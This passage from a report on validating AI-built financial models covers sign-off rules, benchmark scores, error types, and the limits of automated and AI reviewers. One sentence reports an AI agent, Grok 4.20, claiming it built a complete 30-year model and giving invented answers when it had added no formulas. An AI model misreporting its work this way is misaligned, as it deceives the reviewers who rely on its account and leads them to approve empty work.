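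Instead of having the reviewer spend 90 minutes on each of the 1,000 workbooks, the bank could use a threshold to select 100 for proper review and leave out the rest. If errors are spread evenly, the reviewer finds the same number either way, but a threshold lets the bank choose the models where errors would cost most. It also makes clear which models nobody has read, whereas with 90-minute reviews the records would list all 1,000 as reviewed.

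Approvers run out of time sooner. Suppose a committee meets for two hours every month. If it reviews 100 models a year, it has about 14 minutes for each, and if it reviews 1,000, it has less than a minute and a half. In that time the committee can confirm that a validation report exists, but it can hardly discuss its contents.

### The dispute over sign-off

These results support a common objection to sign-off rules, that they mainly determine who gets blamed. An approver who has a few minutes for each model will find few errors. When a missed error surfaces later, the record names the approver, not the manager who chose the agent or set the workload. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

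Ben Green develops the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make it easier to justify using faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it effectively. The public should then be able to review this evidence.

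Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on bail and benefits, where a person approves one case at a time. A person who approves a financial model decides once on a method that the bank may use for years, and can ask for a validation report first. Approval is therefore more likely to be meaningful at a bank, but only if the bank gives the approver time to read the report.

The main reply to the objection is that sign-off can prevent errors even if the approver never finds one. A developer who expects questions about the loss rate has a reason to record where it came from, and an approver who expects to answer for a model has a reason to refuse it without a validation report. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some experimental support for this. People in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when the researchers held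 them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But accountability can also backfire, as it did with the loan officers who inflated credit ratings in Brown and colleagues' study.

In the break-even example, an error in a $25 million model costs $50,000. If sign-off takes an hour of the approver's time at $150, it covers its cost if it prevents one error in every 333 models. Even a small improvement in how developers work would be enough, so the approver's low detection rate is not a decisive argument against sign-off.

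The calculation changes if the bank replaces inspection with sign-off. In the same example, reviewers catch 12 of the 20 errors in every 100 models. If managers drop those reviews because a senior person now approves everything, sign-off has to prevent 12 errors per 100 models to keep the number of errors the same. No evidence here shows that accountability has so large an effect. The objection is therefore strong against sign-off alone, but much weaker against sign-off that follows a real inspection.

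The wording of the sign-off also matters. The OCC states that it used AI to help prepare its examiner framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. A statement like this establishes responsibility but doesn't show what the person checked or changed. A bank could have approvers record which assumptions they questioned, what they sent back and how long they spent.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the approver. In 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, said that most of the responsibility lay with the companies using AI and suggested they share it with the companies that provide it, as cloud computing customers and providers do. He also wanted banks to establish clear accountability before moving from AI that informs people to AI that assists them, and again before moving to AI that acts for them (ABA Banking Journal, *Hsu*, 2024). Inside a bank,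 the manager who decides how many models each approver receives could sign for that decision, because the approver cannot control it.

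## How often AI-built financial models are wrong

How much a bank gains from human review depends on how many errors there are to find. In 2026, several companies and research groups had AI agents build financial models and graded the results. Even the best agents got a large share of the numbers wrong, though newer agents did clearly better than older ones. These scores measure how much of a model is right, but a bank setting a review threshold needs to know how many of its models contain an error that matters.

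### How a test of model building works

An expert writes a task and builds a correct reference model for it. The agent receives the same request and source files and builds its own workbook. A grader then scores the workbook against a rubric, a list of specific checks each worth a set number of points. For example, *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) checks whether revenue for 2031 is within 2% of $10,342 million, and whether the valuation sheet takes its discount rate from the sheet that calculates it. The score is the share of points the agent earns.

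Grading takes experts a long time, so most tests use an AI judge, which can raise the scores. Krumdick and colleagues report that an AI judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on the 25 tasks of the FrontierFinance benchmark, but experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. They found that the judge consistently overrated the AI agents' work.

Answer keys can be wrong too. Kundurthy and colleagues illustrate one kind of check with a company whose value rises from $3,820 million to $4,205 million when the discount rate goes from 8.5% to 10%. A higher discount rate should lower the value. A similar error in a real rubric would penalise the agents that got the answer right.

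Rubrics give partial credit, so two models with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose a valuation has 100 equally weighted checks. One agent's model fails 20 of them, all for fonts, labels and number formats, so it scores 80% with no material error. Another agent's model scores 99%, failing only the check on the discount rate, which is set at 9% instead of 8%. This error is material. In the earlier example of a business producing $100 million a year, it lowers the valuation by about $240 million.

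An agent can also score high on average and still produce very few flawless models. If each model had a 99% chance of passing each of 100 independent checks, only 37% of models would pass all of them.

### Correct formulas with wrong numbers

The largest published comparison is the *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Its 103 tasks resemble the work of junior analysts in investment banks and private equity firms, and each would take an expert at least five hours. The published scores come from 51 tasks that the company keeps private so that AI developers cannot train on them.

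The agent does each task twice. It first fills in a template and is scored on the share of graded cells that match the reference model. It then builds the workbook from scratch, and an AI judge grades it using a rubric with separate checks for numbers, formulas and presentation. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest combined score, 76.67%. Claude Opus 5.5 had 75.94%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 75.24% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.70%.

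When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the numerical ones. None of the 77 AI models in the table passed more than 69% of the numerical checks. Vals AI explains that a formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong value. In the invented bank's workbook, the formula "loans × loss rate" is correct whether the loss rate is 2% or 0.2%, so a reviewer who read only the formulas would miss an error in the rate.

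Kundurthy and colleagues found a similar gap in May 2026, and a larger one when they changed an input after the agent had finished. On 75 tasks that involved extending an existing workbook, five AI models passed between 49% and 68% of the formula checks, 20% to 48% of the checks on final values, and 15% to 37% of the checks on whether results updated correctly after a change. The last figures are the most worrying for a bank that uses the same workbook every quarter, because a reserve that was right in March could be wrong in June.

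The same study included nine held-out tasks in which the agent built a workbook from a written request. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 66.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 59.9%. The agents did better on these than on the extension tasks, perhaps because they did not have to work around someone else's formulas.

Vals AI warns that high scores represent "substantial but incomplete work, not client-ready deliverables". Popularity is an even weaker guide to quality. *SpreadsheetArena* (2026) ranks AI models by which spreadsheets people prefer, and reports that experts found even highly ranked models did not reliably follow professional practice in finance.

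### How much newer AI models have improved

Scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared because the tasks, rubrics and judges differ. The Excel Modeling Benchmark includes both the AI models that Kundurthy and colleagues tested and those models' successors, so it shows how much each developer improved on the same tasks.

| Developer | Tested in *BLUEFIN* | Score | Developer's best by October 2026 | Score |
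|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.73% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 64.54% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.34% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 52.62% | Gemini 4 Argon | 75.24% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 11.74% | Grok 4.7 | 66.99% |

The *BLUEFIN* scores therefore probably understate what current agents can do, as do the FrontierFinance scores, which are for even older AI models. But a newer version is not always better at this work. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, though a difference of less than a point means little with 51 tasks.

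Vals AI has replaced the version behind these scores with version 1.1, which uses a different AI judge, so scores from the two versions can't be compared to measure progress. The October table also lacks some later AI models. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, led another index from Vals AI (2026) on 16 November with 71.31%, but that index also covers other kinds of work, so it is a weak measure of how well an AI builds financial models.

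### Difficulty, size and software

Agents do worse on long chains of calculation. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data but only 70% on leveraged buyout and discounted cash flow models. A wrong figure in a summary usually affects one table, while one in a valuation affects every later step. If each of 50 linked steps were right 99% of the time, the final result would be right only 61% of the time.

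Yen and colleagues directly measured how task difficulty affects AI agents' scores. Their MBABench tasks come from two modelling competitions and a training company, and experts rated the difficulty of each task. Using AI models from about August 2026, the best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on tasks that require little financial expertise. The best score was 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate could not do without help from an experienced modeller. The benchmark has few tasks harder than these.

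A workbook can also be too large for an agent to read reliably. Kundurthy and colleagues report that AI systems answering questions about financial spreadsheets in the FinSheet-Bench test were less accurate on larger and more complex files. In their own test, the best AI model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.0% on 36 questions about existing workbooks, many of which required changing an assumption and tracing its effects. Some of the starting files in MBABench were too big for the smaller AI models to process at once. A bank's loan records may be larger still, so an agent that builds a small company valuation well may misread a table of 50,000 loans.

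The score also depends on the software around the AI model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better in their developers' own products than in the simpler software that Yen and colleagues wrote. In an earlier generation, Anthropic's Excel add-in produced worse spreadsheets than its ordinary web assistant and hard-coded more of the numbers. A bank that chooses a product because its AI model topped a benchmark may therefore get results quite different from the benchmark's.

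### AI agents and human experts on the same tasks

An error rate of 30% would be less alarming if people did no better. To compare people with the agents, Krumdick and colleagues had human experts build ten of the same models. Other experts graded them with the same rubrics and judged whether each model would take less work to rebuild from scratch than to repair.

| Builder | Average score | Lowest and highest | Easier to rebuild |
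|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 67.6% and 88.6% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 49.2% and 80.6% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 35.3% and 76.1% | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4's average score was close to the experts', and it beat them on three of the ten tasks, but its worst financial model was much worse than theirs. For a bank, this matters more than the average, since one unusable valuation can cost more than several good ones save. With only ten tasks, the difference between one and two models that need rebuilding could easily be chance, but a count of six is less likely to be.

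The human experts and the agents also made different kinds of errors. The experts' formulas worked and a reviewer could follow them, but some of their forecasts were simplistic, such as a constant growth rate with no clear reason. The agents were good at collecting data and explaining their approach, but they often linked the wrong cells or typed in numbers instead of using formulas. A reviewer used to questioning colleagues' forecasts may need to go back to checking cell references.

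These experts took their time over each model, so their work may be better than what a hurried analyst produces. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use show worse results. According to Kundurthy and colleagues, Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 50 of these spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, some with effects of up to $100 million. Kundurthy and colleagues also cite Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, which had to correct its accounts by $1.1 billion in 2003 because of spreadsheet errors.

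An error rate of about 1% per cell implies a high rate per workbook. If each formula had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 13% of workbooks with 200 formulas would be free of errors. The true share is probably higher because people copy formulas, so one mistake often accounts for a whole row of wrong cells. Many errors also have no important effect. Still, the audits suggest that a bank should not treat its human-built models as an error-free standard.

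The audits and the AI benchmarks also measure different things. An audit's error rate is the share of all formula cells that are wrong, while a benchmark score is the share of available points earned, under a rubric that concentrates on the most important cells. A 1% error rate for people and a 23% shortfall for Fable 5.1 therefore do not show that the AI is 23 times worse.

### Five kinds of error a reviewer may see

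The benchmarks use different names for errors, but a reviewer with a finished workbook can sort most of them by how they look.

| Error | What the reviewer sees | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Broken formula | An error message or an empty result | 1,044 error values among 1,782 formulas |
| Wrong input | An ordinary number from the wrong place or period | Daily production volume in place of capital spending |
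| Hard-coded number | A typed value where a formula should be | A spending ratio of 0.26 typed into a formula |
| Unsound assumption | A clear input without a good reason | A constant growth rate that ignores a visible trend |
| Plausible result from wrong logic | A reasonable total and working formulas | A cash forecast that counts only one side of a change |

**Broken formulas** are the easiest errors to notice. The workbook with 1,044 error values contained a deliberate loop, in which interest depends on debt, debt on cash and cash on interest. Excel can solve such a loop by repeating the calculation, but the software that Anthropic's web assistant used could not. Software can prevent most of these errors. Yen and colleagues built formula checks into their agent software, and no error values remained in any of more than 1,850 attempts, though many of the workbooks were still wrong.

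**Wrong inputs** are harder to see because the cell contains a normal number. The capital spending example comes from a merger model in *BLUEFIN*, where Opus 4.7 linked to the wrong row of an existing sheet. Kundurthy and colleagues also found figures from the wrong quarter and percentages in the wrong form, such as 5.0 instead of 0.05. Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If the invented bank's agent entered the 2% loss rate as 2, anybody would notice an $800 million reserve on $400 million of loans. If it took 1.8% from the previous year's table, probably nobody would notice that the reserve was $7.2 million instead of $8 million.

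**Hard-coded numbers** are often correct on the day the agent types them, so checking the results doesn't catch them. In tests by Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 typed plain numbers into 24.7% of the cells on its answer sheets. Claude's Excel add-in once hard-coded an entire model. If the reserve cell contains 8,000,000 instead of a formula, it will still show $8 million after the finance department raises the loss rate to 3%.

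**Unsound assumptions** are probably the errors that benchmarks measure least well. A grader can compare a result with a reference value only if the task fixes the important assumptions in advance, as many of these tasks do, although FrontierFinance leaves more of the forecasting to the agent. The riskiest part of the bank's credit loss workbook is the choice of past losses behind the 2%, and an agent could do very well on most of these benchmarks and still make that choice badly.

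**Plausible results from wrong logic** appeared even in a very easy task about money that customers owed a company. Four of the agents that Yen and colleagues tested deducted $100,000 from cash when the amount owed increased, but none added it back when the amount owed later fell. Every formula worked, but each agent reported a believable second-year cash balance of $1.275 million instead of the correct $1.375 million.

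All four made the same mistake, so a bank that asked a second agent to rebuild the forecast would have got the same wrong answer and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. The shared mistake also supports the cumulative limits discussed earlier.

Discounting at the wrong time of year, another recurring error in *BLUEFIN*, also gives believable results. If a model treats cash that arrives at the end of each year as arriving at the beginning, it discounts every payment by one year too little. At a discount rate of 8%, this makes the valuation 8% too high, well within the range by which two honest analysts might differ.

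Some agents also describe work they have not done. On one hard task, Grok 4.20 added no formulas but reported that it had built a complete 30-year model and gave invented answers. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would approve an empty model.

### How a wrong row reaches a valuation

In one *BLUEFIN* task, the agent had to add a sheet of monthly operating costs to a company's financial model and connect it to the income statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro linked the office rent to a blank cell, so the rent became zero. It also linked every later cost to a cell one row off, and the wrong figures passed into the income statement. The workbook earned 32% of the points.

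The task ended there, but in a valuation the error would carry into later calculations. Suppose a company has the four annual costs below, in millions of dollars, and an agent reads each cost from the row above the correct one.

| Cost | Correct | One row off |
|---|---|---|
| Office rent | 3.0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Software | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Marketing | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.5 |

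The total is $2 million too low because it leaves out the marketing cost. The rent is still counted because it has moved to the insurance line. Profit before tax is therefore $2 million too high. At a tax rate of 25%, annual cash flow is $1.5 million too high.

Suppose the correct cash flow next year is $20 million, growing by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 8%. The correct value is

$20 million / (0.08 − 0.02) = $333 million.

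With the error, it is

$21.5 million / (0.08 − 0.02) = $358 million.

A $2 million mistake in annual costs has added $25 million to the price a buyer might pay. The resulting $358 million does not look suspicious. The best clue is the zero beside office rent, several sheets away from the valuation. A reviewer who noticed it and typed in $3 million would count the rent twice and still leave out the marketing, making the total $7.5 million, which is $1 million too high. The reviewer has to find out why the rent was zero before correcting it.

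### Why a benchmark score is not the error rate

The break-even formula requires p, the chance that a model contains a consequential error. Subtracting the leader's 76.67% from 100% gives about 23%, which is not a sound estimate of p for several reasons.

The 23% is the share of points lost, not the share of models with errors. An agent could lose 23% of the points on every model, in which case every model would be wrong, or lose all the points on about a quarter of its models and none on the rest. Some of the points were lost for formatting errors, which cost a bank little.

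The tasks differ from much of a bank's work. They come mostly from investment banking, private equity and modelling competitions, and none of the published task categories covers expected credit losses or insurance reserves. A bank's analysts may also give the agent better data than the benchmark does, or correct obvious mistakes before they submit a model.

The share of models that the FrontierFinance graders would rebuild is closer to p, because it counts whole models. However, it may understate p, because a model can be worth repairing and still contain an expensive error. The sample is also very small, and two failures in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. That range puts the review threshold anywhere from about $9 million to $200 million, using the earlier figures of $6,000 for a review, a 60% chance of finding an error and a loss of 0.2% of the amount covered.

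The bank therefore has to estimate p from its own models. It would need:

- a random sample of finished AI-built models, including small ones and ones that staff never registered
- a record of the agent, its version, the instructions and the type of model
- a review thorough enough to find most errors, ideally with a separate rebuild of the important calculations
- the effect of each error in money, and whether anyone would have found it before use

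The bank must also define "consequential" before it starts, and use the same definition for p and for s, the average loss from an error. Suppose 20% of its models contain an error, with an average loss of 0.3% of the amount covered, and 5% contain a serious error, with an average loss of 1%. The first pair gives an expected loss of 0.06% and the second 0.05%, so the bank could use either pair. Combining the 20% with the 1% would give 0.2% and make the threshold far too low.

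Reviewers miss errors, so the bank cannot just count the ones they report. It can have two people review the same models separately and compare their findings. Suppose they examine 100 models. One finds consequential errors in 12, the other in 10, and six models are on both lists. The first reviewer has found six of the second's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. The estimated number of wrong models is then

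12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

or 20% of the sample. The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Panko's experiment suggests that they are not, so the true number is probably higher.

Even with perfect reviewers, finding 20 wrong models in a sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which would put the threshold between roughly $18 million and $41 million. Reviewing each model twice, at $6,000 per review, would cost $1.2 million. A large bank could reduce this cost by including models it already has to review, as long as it also samples small models, which may have a different error rate. The bank would need a new sample whenever the developer made a major change to the agent, since the old error rate might no longer apply.

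## How reliable automated validation is

Automated validation means checking a model with software. It costs far less than human review, so a bank could apply it to every AI-built model, including the many below its review threshold. The methods range from fixed tests of a workbook's arithmetic to AI systems that read the workbook and question its assumptions. Fixed tests are dependable but find only the errors they were designed to find. AI reviewers can find more kinds of error, but in published tests they have missed many.

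### Detection rates and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of errors that it finds. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it reports as errors. Suppose a workbook has 1,500 formulas, eight of them wrong. A tool flags 21 formulas, including six of the wrong ones, so its detection rate is 6/8, or 75%. It also flags 15 of the 1,492 correct formulas, so its false-alarm rate is about 1%.

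Even at that rate, 15 of the tool's 21 reports are false, because correct formulas greatly outnumber wrong ones. The person reading the reports will care more about precision, the share of reports that are real errors, which is 29% here. A detection rate means little without one of the other two figures, since a tool that flagged every formula would find 100% of the errors.

### Fixed tests and recalculation

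A fixed integrity test checks a condition that any sound model of its kind must meet. For example, the two sides of a balance sheet must be equal, and the loans in a workbook must add up to the total in the ledger. Such a test takes almost no effort to repeat and always gives the same result for the same workbook. It cannot find an error that does not break the condition. If the invented bank's agent uses a loss rate of 0.2% instead of 2%, the loans still add up. A test that rejects any loss rate below 1% would catch that mistake but would miss an incorrect rate of 1.8%.

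The tests also have to include the inputs that expose errors. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses six versions of an invented credit scorecard, a formula that turns a borrower's details into a score, to try out ways of measuring validation. The scorecard puts borrowers into three bands by how much of their available credit they use. One version puts a borrower who uses exactly 80% in the middle band instead of the top one, which lowers the estimated probability of default from 15.7% to 11.1%. Only a test at exactly 80% finds this error. The current tests use 40 inputs, including the edges of the bands and the values next to them. An earlier set of tests passed a faulty scorecard that fails on seven of those 40 inputs.

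Recalculation means running the model's own formulas again, often in different software, and comparing the results. It finds totals that the original software never updated. If the tester changes an input first, it also finds numbers that the agent typed in place of formulas. But recalculation repeats any mistake in the formulas or inputs, so $400 million × 0.2% comes to $0.8 million every time, even if one of those inputs is wrong.

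### Independent rebuilding

Rebuilding a model independently means writing a second version from the description of what the model should do, without looking at the original formulas. Software then gives both versions the same inputs and compares the results. In another of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecards, one weight is +0.7 when it should be −0.4. As a result, a borrower who has used 90% of their credit limit gets a score of 561 instead of 536, which is above the approval cut-off of 550. Comparing the scorecard with a correct version exposes the error immediately.

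The bank should compare scores as well as decisions. The borrower at exactly 80% gets about 547 from the faulty scorecard and 536 from the correct one. Both scores lead to a rejection, so comparing only the decisions would miss the error.

Rebuilding a model cannot find an error in the description, because both versions follow it. If the description calls for a loss table that stops before the last recession, the two reserves will match and both will be too low. The versions may also be less independent than they seem. In an early edition of Ahmadi Achachlouei's tests, the second version reused code from the first. In a later edition, the comparison never ran the model it was supposed to check, so every model passed. Both editions had passed all their own checks. A bank can guard against this by deliberately putting an error into a model and confirming that the comparison detects it.

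### Back-testing against outcomes

Back-testing compares a model's predictions with what later happened, so it can expose a wrong assumption even if the formulas match the description. The developer of one of the scorecards claims that its predictions are acceptably close to the outcomes, but one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model predicted 20. A back-test of the whole portfolio could miss this. If the other borrowers had 155 defaults and the model predicted 180, the predicted and actual totals would both be 200.

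Back-testing needs many outcomes to detect a small error. Suppose the invented bank's model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default when the true rate is 4.4%. With 1,000 loans, the bank would expect 40 defaults and see about 44, a difference well within the normal variation of about six. It would need roughly 9,600 loans for the difference to reach two standard deviations, and more if borrowers tend to default together. Back-testing also can't show how a model would perform in a recession if the test period didn't include one, and it can't test a new model that has no outcomes.

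### AI reviewers of logic and assumptions

An AI reviewer reads the workbook, and ideally its source documents, and reports what seems wrong. It can raise questions that nobody wrote a test for, such as why the loss table starts in the year it does. It may also notice missing evidence. In one of the scorecard cases, the developer studied whether to use a borrower's district as an input but recorded only the number of borrowers in each district, not how districts relate to different groups of borrowers or how using them would change who gets approved. The fixed tests do not flag this gap because no calculation is wrong.

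Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built two teams of AI agents at Discover Financial Services, an American credit card company. One team developed models. In the other, which did model risk work, separate agents checked the documentation, rebuilt the model, assessed its design and analysed its outcomes, while a judge agent oversaw them and people could intervene. They demonstrated the teams on data about card fraud, card approvals and portfolio credit risk. But Ahmadi Achachlouei points out that the researchers did not compare the model risk team with a workflow of fixed tests, so it is unclear how much the agents added.

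An AI reviewer can look useful by repeating what the fixed tests found. The six scorecards contain five faults, and the fixed tests report three. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote a simple script that only restates the test results, and it also scores three out of five. A second script, which asks for more evidence on every case, gets the same score while making 12 unnecessary requests. A third reports nine of 14 harmless differences as defects and still scores three. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes crediting an AI reviewer only with faults that the fixed tests did not report, but has not yet tested a real AI agent this way.

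### Why planted errors are better evidence

Researchers can test an AI reviewer by comparing its findings with a human reviewer's, or by planting known errors in a model and counting how many the AI finds. Agreement with people is weaker evidence because people miss errors too. Suppose a workbook contains ten errors. A person finds six, close to the average in Panko's experiment, and the AI finds the same six. They agree completely, but the comparison doesn't reveal the four errors they both missed. When researchers plant the errors, they know the total in advance.

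Verhoek, Serip and Zhang presented *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models* at a November 2026 conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics research. The study measured how well an agent running on Anthropic's Claude agreed with human reviewers when checking four models of the cost of medical treatments, one of which had 54 sheets. The agent reported all the major and moderate problems the reviewers had identified, and agreed with them on 95% of the minor ones. Each check took 28 to 116 minutes and cost $1 to $15.

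The agent also found problems that the human reviewers had missed, so the human list was incomplete and the 100% is not a detection rate. The conference abstract gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of problems on which the percentages are based. All three researchers work for the drug company AstraZeneca. The study suggests that an AI reviewer can follow a long checklist cheaply, but it covered only four health models, so it does not show how well such a reviewer would check a bank's models.

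Planted errors have drawbacks too. They may differ from the errors that AI agents make. A financial model may also contain errors that nobody planted, and if the reviewer reports one, the researchers may wrongly count it as a false alarm.

### Results with planted errors

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 tasks in which financial experts planted errors of ten types in business workbooks. The workbooks averaged 21 sheets and 657 cells that needed correcting. The AI models had to find and repair the errors without knowing their types or locations. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks, and the others fully repaired between 3% and 10%.

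A repair counted only if every cell in the finished workbook was right, so the 12% is not a detection rate. On average, Opus 4.6 corrected 50% of the target cells. By type of error, this ranged from 87% of the cells affected by a wrong plus or minus sign to 18% of those affected by formulas that displayed an error message. Such messages are easy to notice, so the difficulty was probably in finding the cause, which could be several sheets away. An analysis of Opus 4.6's failures across the benchmark found that it often inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells.

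The scores date from March 2026, and the *SpreadsheetBench* leaderboard (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) listed no newer models in June. Newer AI models are clearly better than Opus 4.6 at building financial models and may also be better at repairing them.

Tracelight (2026), which sells an AI tool for spreadsheets, measured detection more directly. It planted 480 errors, such as broken links and totals that left out a row, in 80 Excel models and asked three systems to find them without changing anything. Its own tool found 68%, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 31%. Tracelight chose the errors and did the scoring, so an independent test might well show a smaller gap.

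Tracelight gives precision only in relative terms, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Each financial model contained six planted errors, of which Opus 4.8 found about 2.2. It made more than 25 reports per model, so fewer than one in ten matched a planted error. Tracelight's reports were about twice as precise, so most of them did not match one either. Many of the unmatched reports from Opus were comments on style or documentation and may have been correct, but a person still has to read all the reports to find the two or so that identify planted errors.

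Similar problems occur in code review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers tend to reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. A bank that tells its AI reviewer to be stricter may therefore get more false alarms without finding more errors.

### When the builder and the reviewer share errors

An AI reviewer is useful only if it notices what the AI builder got wrong, and AI systems often get the same things wrong. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two reviewers miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss an error is

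m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first part is the probability if their misses are unrelated, and the second adds the effect of shared weaknesses. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If r is 0, both miss 16%. If r is 0.5, both miss

0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%.

The second reviewer still helps, but only half as much as the bank would expect if it assumed independence.

The formula also applies to a builder and a reviewer, where m₁ is the share of steps the builder gets wrong and m₂ is the share the reviewer would misjudge. If both rates are 10% and the mistakes are unrelated, 1% of steps are wrong and go unnoticed. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, so the reviewer would miss 55% of the builder's errors even though it misjudges only 10% of all steps.

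Two studies measured r between language models judging text. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges on 1,133 pairs of answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined nine. The table shows what the measured correlations would imply for two reviewers that each miss 40% of errors.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated misses | 16% |
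| 0.21 | Average in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 21% |
| 0.39 | Average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 25% |
| 0.60 | Most similar pair in the nine-judge study | 30% |
| 1 | Identical misses | 40% |

Correlation also limits the value of adding more reviewers. If k reviewers have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. The ten judges were worth about 3.5 and the nine about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, a result that would almost never occur if their errors were independent.

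Using another vendor's AI reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 AI models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. (This is a rate of agreement, so it can't replace r in the formula.) More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The problem may therefore get worse as AI models improve, although they will make fewer errors.

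Majority votes are a poor way to combine reviewers that make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 AI models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98%, but the others often outvoted it. A bank that uses several AI reviewers should therefore look into a problem even if only one reports it. The bank would find more errors but would also get every reviewer's false alarms.

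None of these studies had one AI review a financial model that another had built. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which surveys research on AI code review, found no study that directly measured the errors shared by a builder and a reviewer working without outside information. It does cite evidence that AI-written tests tend to repeat the weaknesses of AI-written code.

AI models can recognise some of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that they had written and that provably contained security flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21%). The task was fairly easy because the researchers told them what kind of problem to look for. Every program was vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

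If a second AI model finds more errors than the builder finds in its own work, the second model may simply be more capable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the two kinds of review on 30 pieces of work by one AI model, and acknowledges that this design does not separate the effect of the reviewer's independence from the effect of its capability. The information a bank gives the reviewer may matter as much as the choice of AI. A reviewer that sees the ledger and the original loan records can check the builder's figures against them, whereas one that sees only the workbook and the builder's explanation has little to check either against.

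### The proposal to replace human sign-off

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents supersede human inspection of software. A bank could apply this idea to financial models by letting staff use any AI-built model below a certain value once it passes automated validation, without human sign-off. The US guidance offers some support, since a bank may need only to identify and monitor an immaterial model. The OCC also associates "more independent validation" with higher-consequence uses of AI, which suggests that lower-consequence uses may need less.

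The proposal's premise is that human review of a small model costs more than it saves. The earlier break-even calculations support this for full review, but they are a much weaker argument for dropping sign-off, which costs far less.

A further premise is that automated validation finds enough errors to be worth using. It does not have to match a human reviewer, because the alternative for most small models is no review at all. Suppose an AI check costs $15 and finds 37% of errors, as Opus 4.8 did in Tracelight's test. With one model in five wrong and an average loss of 0.2% of the amount covered, the check pays for itself above

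$15 / (0.2 × 0.37 × 0.002) ≈ $100,000.

However, someone has to read the reports. If there are 25 and each takes five minutes at $150 an hour, the cost rises to about $328 and the break-even value to $2.2 million. The check would still be worthwhile for a $5 million workbook, but the process would still need people. If the bank instead blocked every workbook that received a report, hardly any would pass. If it let the AI make the repairs, the SpreadsheetBench 2 results suggest that many repairs would fail. The bank could block a workbook only when it fails a fixed test, since these failures need little interpretation. That would work, but wrong assumptions would be caught only by monitoring or by chance.

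Setup costs can also outweigh the savings. Ahmadi Achachlouei considers an agent that costs $100,000 to introduce and $100 for each validation, with staff time at $150 an hour. Over ten validations, the agent saves money only if it saves more than 67 hours of staff time on each one, which is impossible if a review takes 40. Over 50 validations, it needs to save more than 14 hours on each. Automation therefore suits banks with many similar small models better than those with a few unusual ones.

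The proposal also assumes that small models cause only small losses. This assumption fails if the models share a flaw. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* notes that such a flaw can come from a common vendor or economic scenario. If the 1,000 workbooks of $5 million each in the earlier example all contained the same error, a 0.2% loss on each would total $10 million. An AI reviewer that misses the error in one workbook will probably miss it in the rest.

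Supporters have a good reply, which is that the bank can have people review a small random sample. If each human review has an independent 60% chance of finding the shared error, five reviews will find it with a probability of

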